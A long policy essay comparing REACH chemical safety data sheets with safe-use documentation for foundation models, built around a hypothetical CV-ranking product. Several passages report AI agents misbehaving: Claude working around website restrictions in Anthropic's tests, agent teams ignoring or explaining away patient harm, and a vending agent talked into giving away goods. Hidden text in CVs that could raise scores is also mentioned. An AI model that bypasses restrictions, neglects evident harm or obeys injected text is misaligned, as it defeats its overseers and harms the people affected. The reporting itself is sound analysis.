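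The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, which makes 240 entries. They found nothing public for 135 of them. The gaps were largest for the products sold to organisations:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Tools for automating business work | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants | 42 of 96 (44%) |

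Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. The rest relied on the underlying model's card or had none. An employer can't learn from a model's card how the finished product turns years of experience into a score, or what happens when a date is missing. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.

HubSpot's Breeze is a typical business product. A customer creates an agent by filling in templates, and the software selects one of OpenAI's models. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested its security, but published neither the method nor the results. It left agent-specific safeguards to the customer. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product that neither side can see in full, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

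An employer that set up such an agent to sort job applications would be doing part of the integrator's work, possibly without realising it. The equivalent in a chemical supply chain would be a repair shop that mixes its own paint.

The 66% figure should be treated with some caution because Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with companies, and business software firms often share security documents only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Sales departments may hold some of the missing information, but an employer comparing products before buying would still have trouble finding it.

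### Model cards for open models

An integrator can download and test an open model freely, but may get very little documentation with it. Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model with a model card. Many of these models are experiments that nobody else uses, so the cards of popular models are a better guide to what a careful integrator would encounter.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models and found that 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. It checked only for keywords, so a card could pass with a single sentence warning that the model may be biased. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and also assessed their depth. More than 90% described the model's architecture and how its developers had measured its performance, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Cards often mentioned limitations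 and bias but rarely described them in detail.

An older and much larger study, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found information on bias for only 18% of 159,000 models. The studies used different samples and categories, so we can't tell from them whether model cards are improving. They do show that developers find it easier to describe how a model works than where it fails.

### Licences that disappear along the way

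For open models, a licence can set some of the conditions that a usage policy would. Suppose a model's licence forbids using it for fully automated decisions about people's rights. A developer trains it further on CVs and publishes the new version under a licence that permits any use. The recruitment software company downloads that version, reads its licence, and never learns of the restriction.

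Developers often seem to drop restrictive licence terms when they build on AI models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to applications, using data on 1.6 million models and about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of applications kept a licence written for AI models that restricts particular uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar drift in licences between original models and models derived from them.

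A developer can license an application's own code differently from the model, as long as they include the model's terms. The researchers searched licence and notice files, so they could have missed restrictions that a developer passed on elsewhere, such as in a product's terms of service. A lost restriction doesn't mean that anyone has broken it, but a user who has never seen it can comply only by chance.

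Even the simplest information gets lost. The most permissive licences set no limits on use and require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice, which usually means copying a file. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled with such a licence lacked the licence text. Among applications built on models that had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice.

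The application developers knew about licensing, since 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own, but few passed on the licence documents of their components. In the chemical inspections, by contrast, only 7% of suppliers had failed to pass on exposure scenarios. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of chemicals, because those suppliers were answering an inspector and because a software developer may regard a copyright notice as a formality, unlike a warning about solvent vapour. Still, if so few developers copy a file that the licence tells them to copy, a voluntary safety warning probably won't be passed on much more often.

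### What the recruitment software company still can't find out

Punzi and colleagues' checklist for integrators has 94 items and 488 questions. An integrator can answer many of the questions by itself, for example by inventing applicants who differ only in language or background and comparing their scores. Other questions cover what the integrator knows about the model's limitations, or how it would cope if an update changed the model's output.

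How much evidence the company can collect depends partly on the kind of model it has chosen. With an open model, its engineers may be able to analyse which parts of a CV most influenced a score, but with a closed one they have to rely much more on model cards and external testing. Punzi and colleagues conclude that Annex XII gives integrators only high-level information. The fuller documents for the authorities include the reasons for the main design choices, which would help an integrator assess its own system. The voluntary Code of Practice leaves most of this gap open, in their view, and model providers have more bargaining power in contract negotiations.

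This legal analysis is convincing, but the researchers developed it with one bank and have yet to evaluate the checklist in real projects. It doesn't measure how providers respond when an integrator asks for more. If nobody has tested the model on Portuguese CVs, the authorities' version won't include an error rate for them either.

Documents can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. The interviewees complained of missing information and models that performed worse than their developers claimed. The sample is small, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also cites research on a significant gap between claimed performance and what independent users observe. The recruitment software company would be unwise to copy a provider's accuracy figure into its own instructions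 without checking it.

### When the customer rejects the conditions

A customer can also receive a provider's conditions of use intact and reject them. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

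The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry about a supplier that could alter it or limit its use. Anthropic saw the designation as punishment for setting conditions on its own product. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

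Claude was reportedly part of a supply chain much like the one in recruitment. Anthropic provided the model, the software company Palantir built it into a targeting system called Maven, and the US military used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

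In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on such strikes. But The Next Web reported that month that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. Military secrecy makes this an extreme case, since few employers, for example, would have grounds to classify their hiring records. Still, a provider that can't find out how a serious failure happened can't tell whether the customer ignored its conditions, whether the conditions were inadequate, or whether the model needs correcting before someone else relies on it.

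## Where does the comparison between chemicals and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

Most of the assumptions REACH makes about firms hold for AI, but many of its assumptions about substances don't. The first kind includes the assumption that the maker of a product knows things its users don't, and the second includes the assumption that a solvent stays the same solvent after the manufacturer sells it.

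In both chains, no single firm has all the knowledge needed to write adequate safe-use conditions. Williams and colleagues note that the developer of a foundation model is unlikely to foresee every modification its customers make, while the customers may lack the access or information to judge the effects. REACH relies largely on users to volunteer information about their work to suppliers, and few suppliers seem to hear from them. An AI regime that also relied on volunteered information would probably work no better.

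Both chains also include many small firms. Williams and colleagues note that individuals as well as large corporations modify foundation models, and they expect the number to grow. REACH exempts firms that use less than a tonne of a chemical a year, but this solution doesn't carry over to AI. The exemption is tolerable partly because a small repair shop can endanger only a few painters, whereas a recruitment software company with five employees can screen a million applicants. Williams and colleagues consider firm size a poor indicator of risk, so regulators who want to spare small AI firms some paperwork should first consider how many people those firms' products affect.

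Trade secrets limit disclosure in both industries, but chemical manufacturers can still pass on conditions for safe use without revealing theirs. An exposure scenario specifies how effective a paint maker's extraction must be without disclosing how the solvent is made. A model provider could likewise publish an error rate for Portuguese dates without revealing its training data or the model's design. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold details of how a product is made, but a much weaker reason to withhold test results, although providers may dislike competitors quoting them.

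### A product that changes after the sale

A model provider can replace a model without changing its name, whereas a solvent already delivered stays the same even if new research changes its safety data sheet. Safe-use conditions for AI therefore have to name the version they cover and lapse when the provider replaces it.

Medicines offer a better precedent than chemicals for handling modified AI models. Williams and colleagues describe how, in the EU and UK, a company can make a slight manufacturing change to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval in advance for changes that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. A company that makes a generic copy has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm that modifies an AI model might similarly have to show that the modified model still meets the original's safety benchmarks.

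The choice of what to compare it with matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some medical devices onto the market because they resemble one it has already cleared. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which examines whether FDA-style oversight would suit foundation models, cites reviews that found "predicate creep". Each device resembles the last, but after several generations the newest has drifted a long way from the one that regulators originally examined. The same could happen to an integrator that checks each new model only against its predecessor. Suppose the model misreads 2% of Portuguese dates, and the rate rises by a fifth with each version, which a modest test could easily miss. After ten versions it would be

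$$2\% \times 1.2^{10} \approx 12.4\%.$$

Customers can also change a model. A paint maker that dilutes the solvent doesn't change its chemistry, but if a firm reacts the solvent with something else to make a new substance, REACH treats that firm as a manufacturer. AI has no clear line between using a model and making a new one. Williams and colleagues compare 15 possible criteria for deciding which modifications or modifiers to regulate. Cost and computing power are relatively easy to measure, but thresholds based on them, such as the EU's computing threshold, miss small, harmful changes. The improvement in a model's abilities is probably a better guide, but nobody can measure it until the modification is finished.

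Even an unmodified model may have abilities that its developer didn't test for. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the resulting risks can spread quickly, with limited possibility of a recall. Chemicals have also caused unexpected harm, but it usually took years of illness to emerge, whereas a customer might discover a model's new ability in an afternoon by writing a better prompt. A provider's list of limitations can therefore only be provisional, so user reports matter more than they do for a well-studied solvent.

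### No dose and no safe level

AI has no agreed version of either number in REACH's risk ratio, the estimated exposure and the safe level, although it is possible to get part of the way. Suppose an employer receives 400 Portuguese CVs a year, the software misreads dates in 15% of them, and a quarter of those errors keep the applicant off the shortlist. The number of people wrongly rejected is

$$400 \times 0.15 \times 0.25 = 15.$$

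If a recruiter reads the rejected applications and catches two thirds of 15 mistakes, 5 remain. This review reduces the harm much as extraction ventilation does in a spray booth, and the employer could compare it with other precautions in the same way.

But there is no safe level to divide the 5 by. The solvent should do the painter no harm below a certain concentration. Processing fewer CVs reduces the number of people who lose an interview, but not how much each of them loses. In this respect the errors resemble carcinogens with no known safe level. Discrimination also depends on a comparison between groups, which has no counterpart in a toxic dose. An error rate of 15% for Portuguese CVs is more troubling when the rate for English ones is 2%.

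An AI regime can reasonably require error rates for particular uses. But how many wrongful rejections an employer may accept is a legal and moral question. Testing cannot settle it the way a chemical assessment can, by showing that the ratio of exposure to the safe limit is below 1.

### Connections made while the product is running

A chemical supplier has to provide the safety data sheet by the first delivery, so the paint maker can find out what its ingredients contain. But an AI agent may choose a search service or a database while it works, and no document then passes between the service's owner and the integrator. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the firms involved. They think these assumptions are brittle for agents, and that agents widen the existing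 gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later attempt, with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", went much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

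This is one case, and journalists have more reason than most office workers to test what they can persuade a machine to do. Still, a good result in one workplace was a poor predictor of the result in the next. Exposure scenarios also generalise from typical workplaces, but the chemical supplier knows which few conditions matter, such as ventilation and task length. For the vending machine, the conditions that mattered included who was talking to it and what they wanted, which are much harder to specify in a document.

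### What a provider can see

A solvent manufacturer can't see how the repair shop uses its product, but a company that runs its AI model on its own servers receives the prompts its customers send, and can refuse to answer them or close an account. An Anthropic employee told CyberScoop that the company identified a Chinese operation using automated classifiers, which flagged suspicious activity for investigators to analyse with Claude's help. The investigators look at many prompts and answers together, because a single request about scanning for vulnerabilities could come from an attacker or a defender.

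An AI provider can build some of its safe-use conditions into the service, so those conditions apply whether or not anyone reads them. It can also learn about unexpected uses without waiting for customers to describe them. This is a large advantage over chemicals, where safe use depends heavily on someone reading the safety data sheet.

But the provider can see only what passes through its service. It might notice that a customer is ranking CVs, but it can't tell whether a recruiter reads the rejected ones. A misread date also looks like any other answer unless someone checks it against the CV, so monitoring is better suited to catching attackers than ordinary mistakes. Employers may also have good reasons not to want a supplier reading their applicants' documents. And if the integrator downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the provider sees no more than the solvent manufacturer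 does. Written conditions are therefore still needed for any use the provider can't see, including all use of a downloaded model.

### When the product departs from its conditions

An AI agent, unlike a solvent, can break its conditions of use even when everyone using it intends to follow them. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The report covers Anthropic's own tests and use, so it doesn't establish how often customers' agents do the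 same.

Some precautions are therefore weaker than they seem. An integrator that instructs an agent not to email applicants is relying on the agent to comply, much as an employer relies on a painter to put on a mask. An agent with no access to an email account has far fewer ways to break the rule. EU workplace law ranks extraction above masks for a similar reason, and an AI regime could rank limits on access above instructions. Anthropic has used both approaches: it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

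### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A paint maker using the lead component method assumes that precautions for the riskiest ingredient are usually enough for the whole tin. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that a product made of well-behaved models behaves well. The Gradient Institute (2025) warns that a group of safe agents may not be safe as a group. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) supports this warning with experiments on 12 business and software tasks. Groups of agents produced more useful solutions than a single agent but followed ethical and safety aims less well.

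Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of

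$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

The agents therefore had to weigh lives against money. The researchers gave the job to either a single agent or a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An integrator couldn't have predicted either result from how the model behaved on its own, or from the other result.

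In chemical terms, these teams were mixtures with only one ingredient. Nine litres of the same solvent are still that solvent, and a formulator could not have picked out the riskiest component of these teams because all nine were identical.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points.

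Another Claude model classified the behaviour behind that result, and it had access to the outcome of each run. This may have biased it towards finding failings in the bad runs, even though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document written by the project manager with one programmer that was allowed to change any part of the software. The document alone raised the sepsis score by about 15 points on average, apparently by making the agents more cautious, but it hardly affected whether any of them tested the whole system. This is a reason to doubt that AI products can be made safe mainly by passing documents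 along.

The experiments used tasks where earlier work had found a gap, set incompatible goals and tested only Anthropic's models, so the numbers can't be applied to ordinary products. They also didn't cover separate companies. But recruitment software could easily have the same weakness. One component might extract dates, another score experience and a third rank the applicants, and each could meet its specification while nobody checks who is missing from the shortlist.

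A company that wants to fit fuel-saving wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues explain that this certificate covers the modification's effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. An AI regime could similarly require an integrator to test the assembled product whenever it adds or replaces a major component, however well that component is documented.

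### Would another industry be a better guide?

Many people look to medicines as a precedent for AI. The FDA gained the power to review drugs before sale after a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. REACH requires registration rather than approval, so customers can receive faulty safety reports. A regulator that examined the evidence first might catch more of these faulty reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, recommends an approval stage for foundation models and another for some high-risk applications.

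The Institute's own analysis also explains why the fit is imperfect. A medical device has a stated purpose, and regulators broadly know how it could hurt someone. But a model's racial bias might come from the training data, the way the developer cleaned it, the choice of users or the prompts they write. Approval also keeps small companies out, because clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars. And an employer in Lisbon wouldn't learn how to use a model from the fact that it was approved. The Institute would have regulators deal with risks common to many settings at the model level, and with risks that depend on context at the application level. This is close to how REACH separates hazard from exposure.

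Food law is useful for the narrower problem of finding affected products. Its record-keeping rules let authorities trace a contaminated ingredient to the products that contain it. Similar records would help employers find out that their software contains a faulty model, but would not help them decide what to do differently in the meantime.

A more fundamental objection is that product law of any kind suits general-purpose technology poorly, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. REACH handles this problem for solvents, where the same one may go into paint, glue and cleaning products, by assessing one use at a time and generally leaving the rest to the user. That approach could work for software that reads CVs, since the integrator can specify the task, the languages and the checks. It is much harder to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to fill a vacancy, because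 the agent might search applicants' social media or write to their former employers without any firm in the chain having considered those uses. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related argument, that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when agents work in real settings.

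## What would a safe-use document for a foundation model have to say?

Ranking CVs is a narrow enough use for a model provider to assess. The company that makes the ranking software first has to decide whether a model suits the job. It then has to design the product to allow for the model's weaknesses, choose which precautions to build in and which to pass on to employers, and know when to test again.

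A useful safe-use document would list the uses the provider has assessed and supports, and the uses it advises against. For each supported use, it would describe the test conditions, the precautions the result depends on, and the failures the provider found. It would also identify the exact model version it covers and give a contact for questions.

"Recruitment" is too vague to count as a use. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a use by its purpose, the organisation deploying the AI, the people affected, the technical capability and the sector. In this case, an employer's human resources staff choose which applicants to interview by using a model that extracts and scores text. Using the same scores to choose staff for redundancy would be a different use and would need its own test.

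### A pass mark instead of a safe dose

The nearest substitute for a DNEL, the safe exposure level for a chemical, is a test with a pass mark for a stated use.

One candidate for the pass mark in hiring is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help them spot possible discrimination. It compares the share of applicants that an employer selects from each group. If one group's rate was less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally took this as evidence of a discriminatory effect. It is a screening rule rather than a safety limit, so a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, and a higher one doesn't prove that the process is fair. The provider in this example is only borrowing the number, because the rule was written for race, sex and ethnic group rather than the language of a CV, and it has no force in EU law.

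Suppose the provider collects 1,000 English and 1,000 Portuguese CVs from invented applicants with equivalent qualifications. The model scores them, and everyone above a fixed score goes on the shortlist. It shortlists 50% of the English applicants and 36% of the Portuguese ones:

$$\frac{36\%}{50\%} = 0.72.$$

This fails, so the provider changes the conditions and tests again, as the solvent manufacturer did when its ratio was too high. It gives the model a fixed scoring guide, which sets the points for each qualification and tells the model to flag an unclear date instead of guessing. A recruiter also checks the dates in every rejected CV and corrects the score where necessary. The rates are now 50% and 44%:

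$$\frac{44\%}{50\%} = 0.88.$$

This passes, and the provider's document prescribes the scoring guide and the review, just as the exposure scenario prescribed extraction ventilation.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of CVs. With 1,000 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the second ratio runs from about 0.80 to 0.97, so the result only just clears the mark. With 100 in each group, it would run from about 0.65 to 1.18, and the provider couldn't tell a serious disadvantage from none.

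The system passed the second test but still shortlisted 60 fewer Portuguese applicants than English ones, although the two groups were equally qualified. A provider could also pass by making the system reject more English applicants. If the English rate in the first test fell from 50% to 45%, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, but no Portuguese applicant would be better off. Software that shortlisted people at random would also pass, with a ratio of about 1. The document therefore needs to give both shortlisting rates and a separate measure of accuracy, such as the share of dates that the model misreads.

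### What the result covers

The 0.88 applies only to the model version, instructions and applicants in the test. A new version may read dates better or worse. If the integrator tells the model to prefer people with continuous employment, each misread date will take more points off an applicant's score. And if the test used CVs for office jobs in Portugal, it provides little evidence about nurses, or about Brazilian applicants who lay out their CVs differently.

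The length of the shortlist matters too. Suppose the scores after review follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. The gap between 50% and 44% then implies a small difference between the two averages. If an employer raises the cut-off until only 10% of English applicants pass, about 7.6% of Portuguese applicants will pass. The ratio drops to 0.76, so the same software with the same precautions now fails.

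An employer also can't make up for weakening one precaution by strengthening another, as a repair shop sometimes can by scaling, because the provider tested the scoring guide and the review only together. The provider needs to record how fast the reviewers worked, because a recruiter who checks 200 CVs in an hour will probably miss errors that a careful reviewer caught in the test.

### A specimen

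The table contains a hypothetical one-page document from the model provider, and beside it the shorter sheet that the integrator would write for employers.

| | From the provider to the integrator | From the integrator to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Model M, version 2.1, called by its fixed name. Not valid for the general alias or for retrained copies. | This sheet covers release 5 of the software. We will send a new one before we change the model. |
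| **Supported use** | Scoring English and Portuguese CVs to help human resources staff choose whom to interview for office jobs in Portugal. | Use the software to help choose whom to interview for office jobs in Portugal. |
| **Advised against** | Rejecting applicants without human review (failed the test). CVs in other languages, and decisions on promotion or dismissal (not tested). | Don't let the software reject anyone by itself. Don't use it for CVs in other languages, or for promotion or dismissal. |
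| **Conditions tested** | 1,000 CVs in each language, with equivalent qualifications. Scoring guide 3. Half of the English applicants shortlisted. | Ask us first if you plan to shortlist far fewer than half of your applicants. |
| **Required precautions** | Use scoring guide 3 unchanged. Someone who reads the language must check the dates in every rejected CV against the original, at no more than 40 CVs an hour. Pass this requirement on to employers. | Before you reject anyone, have someone who reads the language check the job dates in the CV. Allow an hour for every 40 CVs. |
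| **Result** | Shortlisted: 50% of English and 44% of Portuguese applicants. Ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.97). Pass mark 0.80. Without the precautions, 0.72. | Even with these checks, Portuguese CVs did somewhat worse in tests than equally good English ones. |
| **Known failures** | Before review, misreads employment dates in 15% of Portuguese CVs and 2% of English ones. | The software often misreads dates in Portuguese CVs. This can make people look less experienced than they are. |
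| **When to test again or stop** | Test again after any change to the version, scoring guide, type of job or length of shortlist. | Stop and tell us if one group of applicants keeps missing the shortlist. |
| **Contact** | A named team that answers questions and accepts reports of new failures. | A phone number and email address for the same purposes. |

The provider is well placed to run this test because it can do so once for all its customers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each firm handle the risk work for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the chain. On that principle, the integrator must still test its finished product, because the final ranking also depends on software the provider has never seen.

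The employer's sheet leaves out the ratio and the confidence interval because a human resources department can't do much with them. Many documents for AI models aren't adapted to their readers in this way. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) point to Meta's card for Llama 3.1, where the description of the model's purpose begins with "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They think laypeople may find such information largely inscrutable.

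Writing both a long and a short version takes extra work, and the short one can fall out of date when the long one changes. But people who had to use exposure scenarios complained about their length, so the extra work seems worthwhile.

### Model cards and component lists

Some existing formats have room for much of the specimen. According to *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), the original 2019 model card included a model's main intended use, out-of-scope uses and ethical issues. The difficulty is getting developers to be specific, since a warning that "the model may be biased" wouldn't lead anyone to check Portuguese dates. *RiskRAG* (2025) notes that tools for identifying risks may cover those of text generation in general but miss those of a particular model, such as risks from its training data.

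A more detailed template is on its way to the international standards bodies. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, marks each field as required, recommended or optional. In its default profile for models, a brief description is required, known limitations are at most recommended, and unsuitable uses and separate results for different groups are optional. A provider could therefore leave out the date problem and still conform to the standard.

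However, the draft lets anyone write a profile for a sector that makes optional fields compulsory. Recruitment software companies could write one that requires results for each language and adds a field for precautions, much as paint makers' associations wrote templates for spraying. This looks like the easiest way to produce a document close to the specimen, although the standard would be voluntary.

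Cybersecurity agencies have taken a different approach, based on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems. They include each model's version, a description that can cover known limitations, and a hash, which is a digital fingerprint calculated from the model's file. An integrator that downloads a model could use the hash to confirm that it has the version described. If the model runs on the provider's servers, though, the integrator has no file to check. The group's performance measures cover security and operation, such as uptime and response time, but not how often the model misreads a CV. The group also cautions that a list is not enough to secure the supply chain without tools that use it.

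OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* describes a format for such lists with much more room for safe-use information. The format can record results for a named subset of the test data, such as the Portuguese CVs, and has fields for groups at risk, the harm they face and how to reduce it. An example for the open model Qwen-7B includes a warning that the model reasons less well in languages other than English and Chinese. But the example suggests that developers train the model further, which doesn't help an employer.

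The guide also shows that a correctly structured file can still contain errors. One example gives a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't include the score.

Labels can also mislead. SPDX, another component-list format, has a field called *safetyRiskAssessment* for grading an AI system by the EU's method for general product safety. The field's documentation warns that these categories differ from those in the AI Act. Recruitment software, for example, could get a low grade in this field because it is unlikely to injure anyone physically, but still be high-risk under the Act.

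### The information that each legal duty needs

Schnurr started from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and worked out what the maker of such a system might need from its suppliers. The proposed categories are a basis for discussion, not a reading of what the law already demands:

| Requirement in the AI Act | Information that Schnurr suggests a supplier may provide |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, types of risk identified, measures taken, scope of testing |
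| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and content of the data, quality checks, known gaps, results of bias assessments |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether the supplier's component generates logs, and access to them |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies between contexts, what can make it worse, test methods, vulnerabilities |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Significant changes in purpose, risks or limitations, and updates |
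| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents connected with the component, including those in other customers' systems, and any recall |

The Article 15 categories would give the recruitment software company much of the information that the Act's basic list for model providers omits. A provider that described how performance varies between contexts would have to include any languages it had tested. The categories on incidents would also let one integrator learn from another's problems.

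Schnurr suggests that someone should work out categories for the articles on instructions for deployers and human oversight, but doesn't do it. These articles are the closest to the specimen's precautions. The maker of a recruitment system could receive everything in the table and still not know how many rejected CVs a person should check.

The existing formats compare with the specimen as follows:

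| Item | Amironesei and Dunietz | OWASP CycloneDX | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Schnurr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported uses | Recommended | Users and use cases | Intended application area | Intended purpose |
| Uses advised against | Optional | No separate field | No separate element | Not listed |
| Results for the stated use | Recommended; by group, optional | Scores, including for subsets | Security and operation only | Performance and how it varies |
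| Precautions for the customer | No separate field | Mitigation strategies | Security controls only | Supplier's own measures |
| Known failures | Recommended in some cases | Technical limitations | Part of the model description | Possible errors and their triggers |
| Version | Recommended for models released to others | Included | Included, with a hash | Stated in public information |
| Contact | Recommended for models released to others | Supplier's details | Producer's name | Agreed points of contact |

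The formats are weakest on the uses to avoid and the precautions customers must take, which are also what a repair shop would look for in a safety data sheet.

### Proposals closer to a safety data sheet

The telecoms industry has a data sheet with a similar aim to the specimen's. TM Forum's *IG1232 AI Model Data Sheet Specification v1.1.0* is meant to help potential users decide whether a model suits their purpose and how to deploy it safely.

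Another proposal deals with problems found after a model's release. Software companies already use a format called VEX to tell customers whether a known security flaw affects a particular product. *Building Trust* (2024) suggests adapting it into a Hazards Exposure eXchange, or HEX, for safety problems in AI models. The supplier would identify the hazard, where it arose and which uses it affects. If the model misread Portuguese dates, for example, the supplier could tell the recruitment software company that its use was affected, and tell a company that uses the same model to draft job advertisements that its use was not.

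This would suit AI better than reissuing a long document every time someone finds a fault. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) takes up the idea as a way to track hazards that people have reported and developers have fixed. But HEX is still only a proposal, and *Building Trust* leaves important fields for further research, including how a supplier would justify telling a customer that a hazard doesn't affect it.

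### Too many uses to assess

A general-purpose model has far more uses than its provider could test, so the provider could limit its assessment to the uses it supports, as under REACH. It could start with the high-risk uses that it advertises or that many of its customers share, and mark all other uses as not assessed. An integrator with an unlisted use would then know that it had to assess that use itself.

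Testing a single use needn't take a prohibitive amount of work. The first recruitment test produced 1,140 rejected CVs, which one person could review in less than 30 hours at 40 an hour. Preparing realistic CVs and judging which were equivalent would take longer, and the provider would have to repeat some of the work for each new version. That is still less work than having 40 integrators run the same test separately.

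For an agent with open-ended tasks, the provider could assess narrower jobs, such as searching a company's own files, and state that it hasn't assessed the rest.

### Helping attackers and rivals

Some information about a model's weaknesses would help people exploit them. If hidden text in a CV could raise an applicant's score, publishing the exact wording would show applicants how to do it. Publishing an error rate for Portuguese dates would be much less risky, because an attacker gains little from knowing that the model sometimes misreads them.

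Schnurr suggests choosing how to share information according to how sensitive it is. A provider could publish the model's purpose and main functions, share performance results with integrators under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Barrett and colleagues similarly accept that developers may leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. Schnurr acknowledges that disclosing only to a regulator raises a legal problem, because the Act requires suppliers to inform the maker of the high-risk system, not the authorities.

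Confidential sharing may be enough to protect a provider from rivals, but a small integrator would have to negotiate an agreement with each provider before it could compare their models. The integrator will also have to tell employers how accurate its own product is, so rivals may learn something about the model anyway. For a test of a stated use, publishing the result and keeping the test CVs private seems a better compromise. Keeping the CVs private would also stop developers from training their models on them.

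### Turning the document into a disclaimer

A provider might use the document mainly to protect itself. It could advise against every high-risk use, or tell customers to have a person verify all output, knowing that nobody will. Documentation often serves this purpose already. Amironesei and Dunietz give protection from liability as one reason for listing prohibited uses of a dataset.

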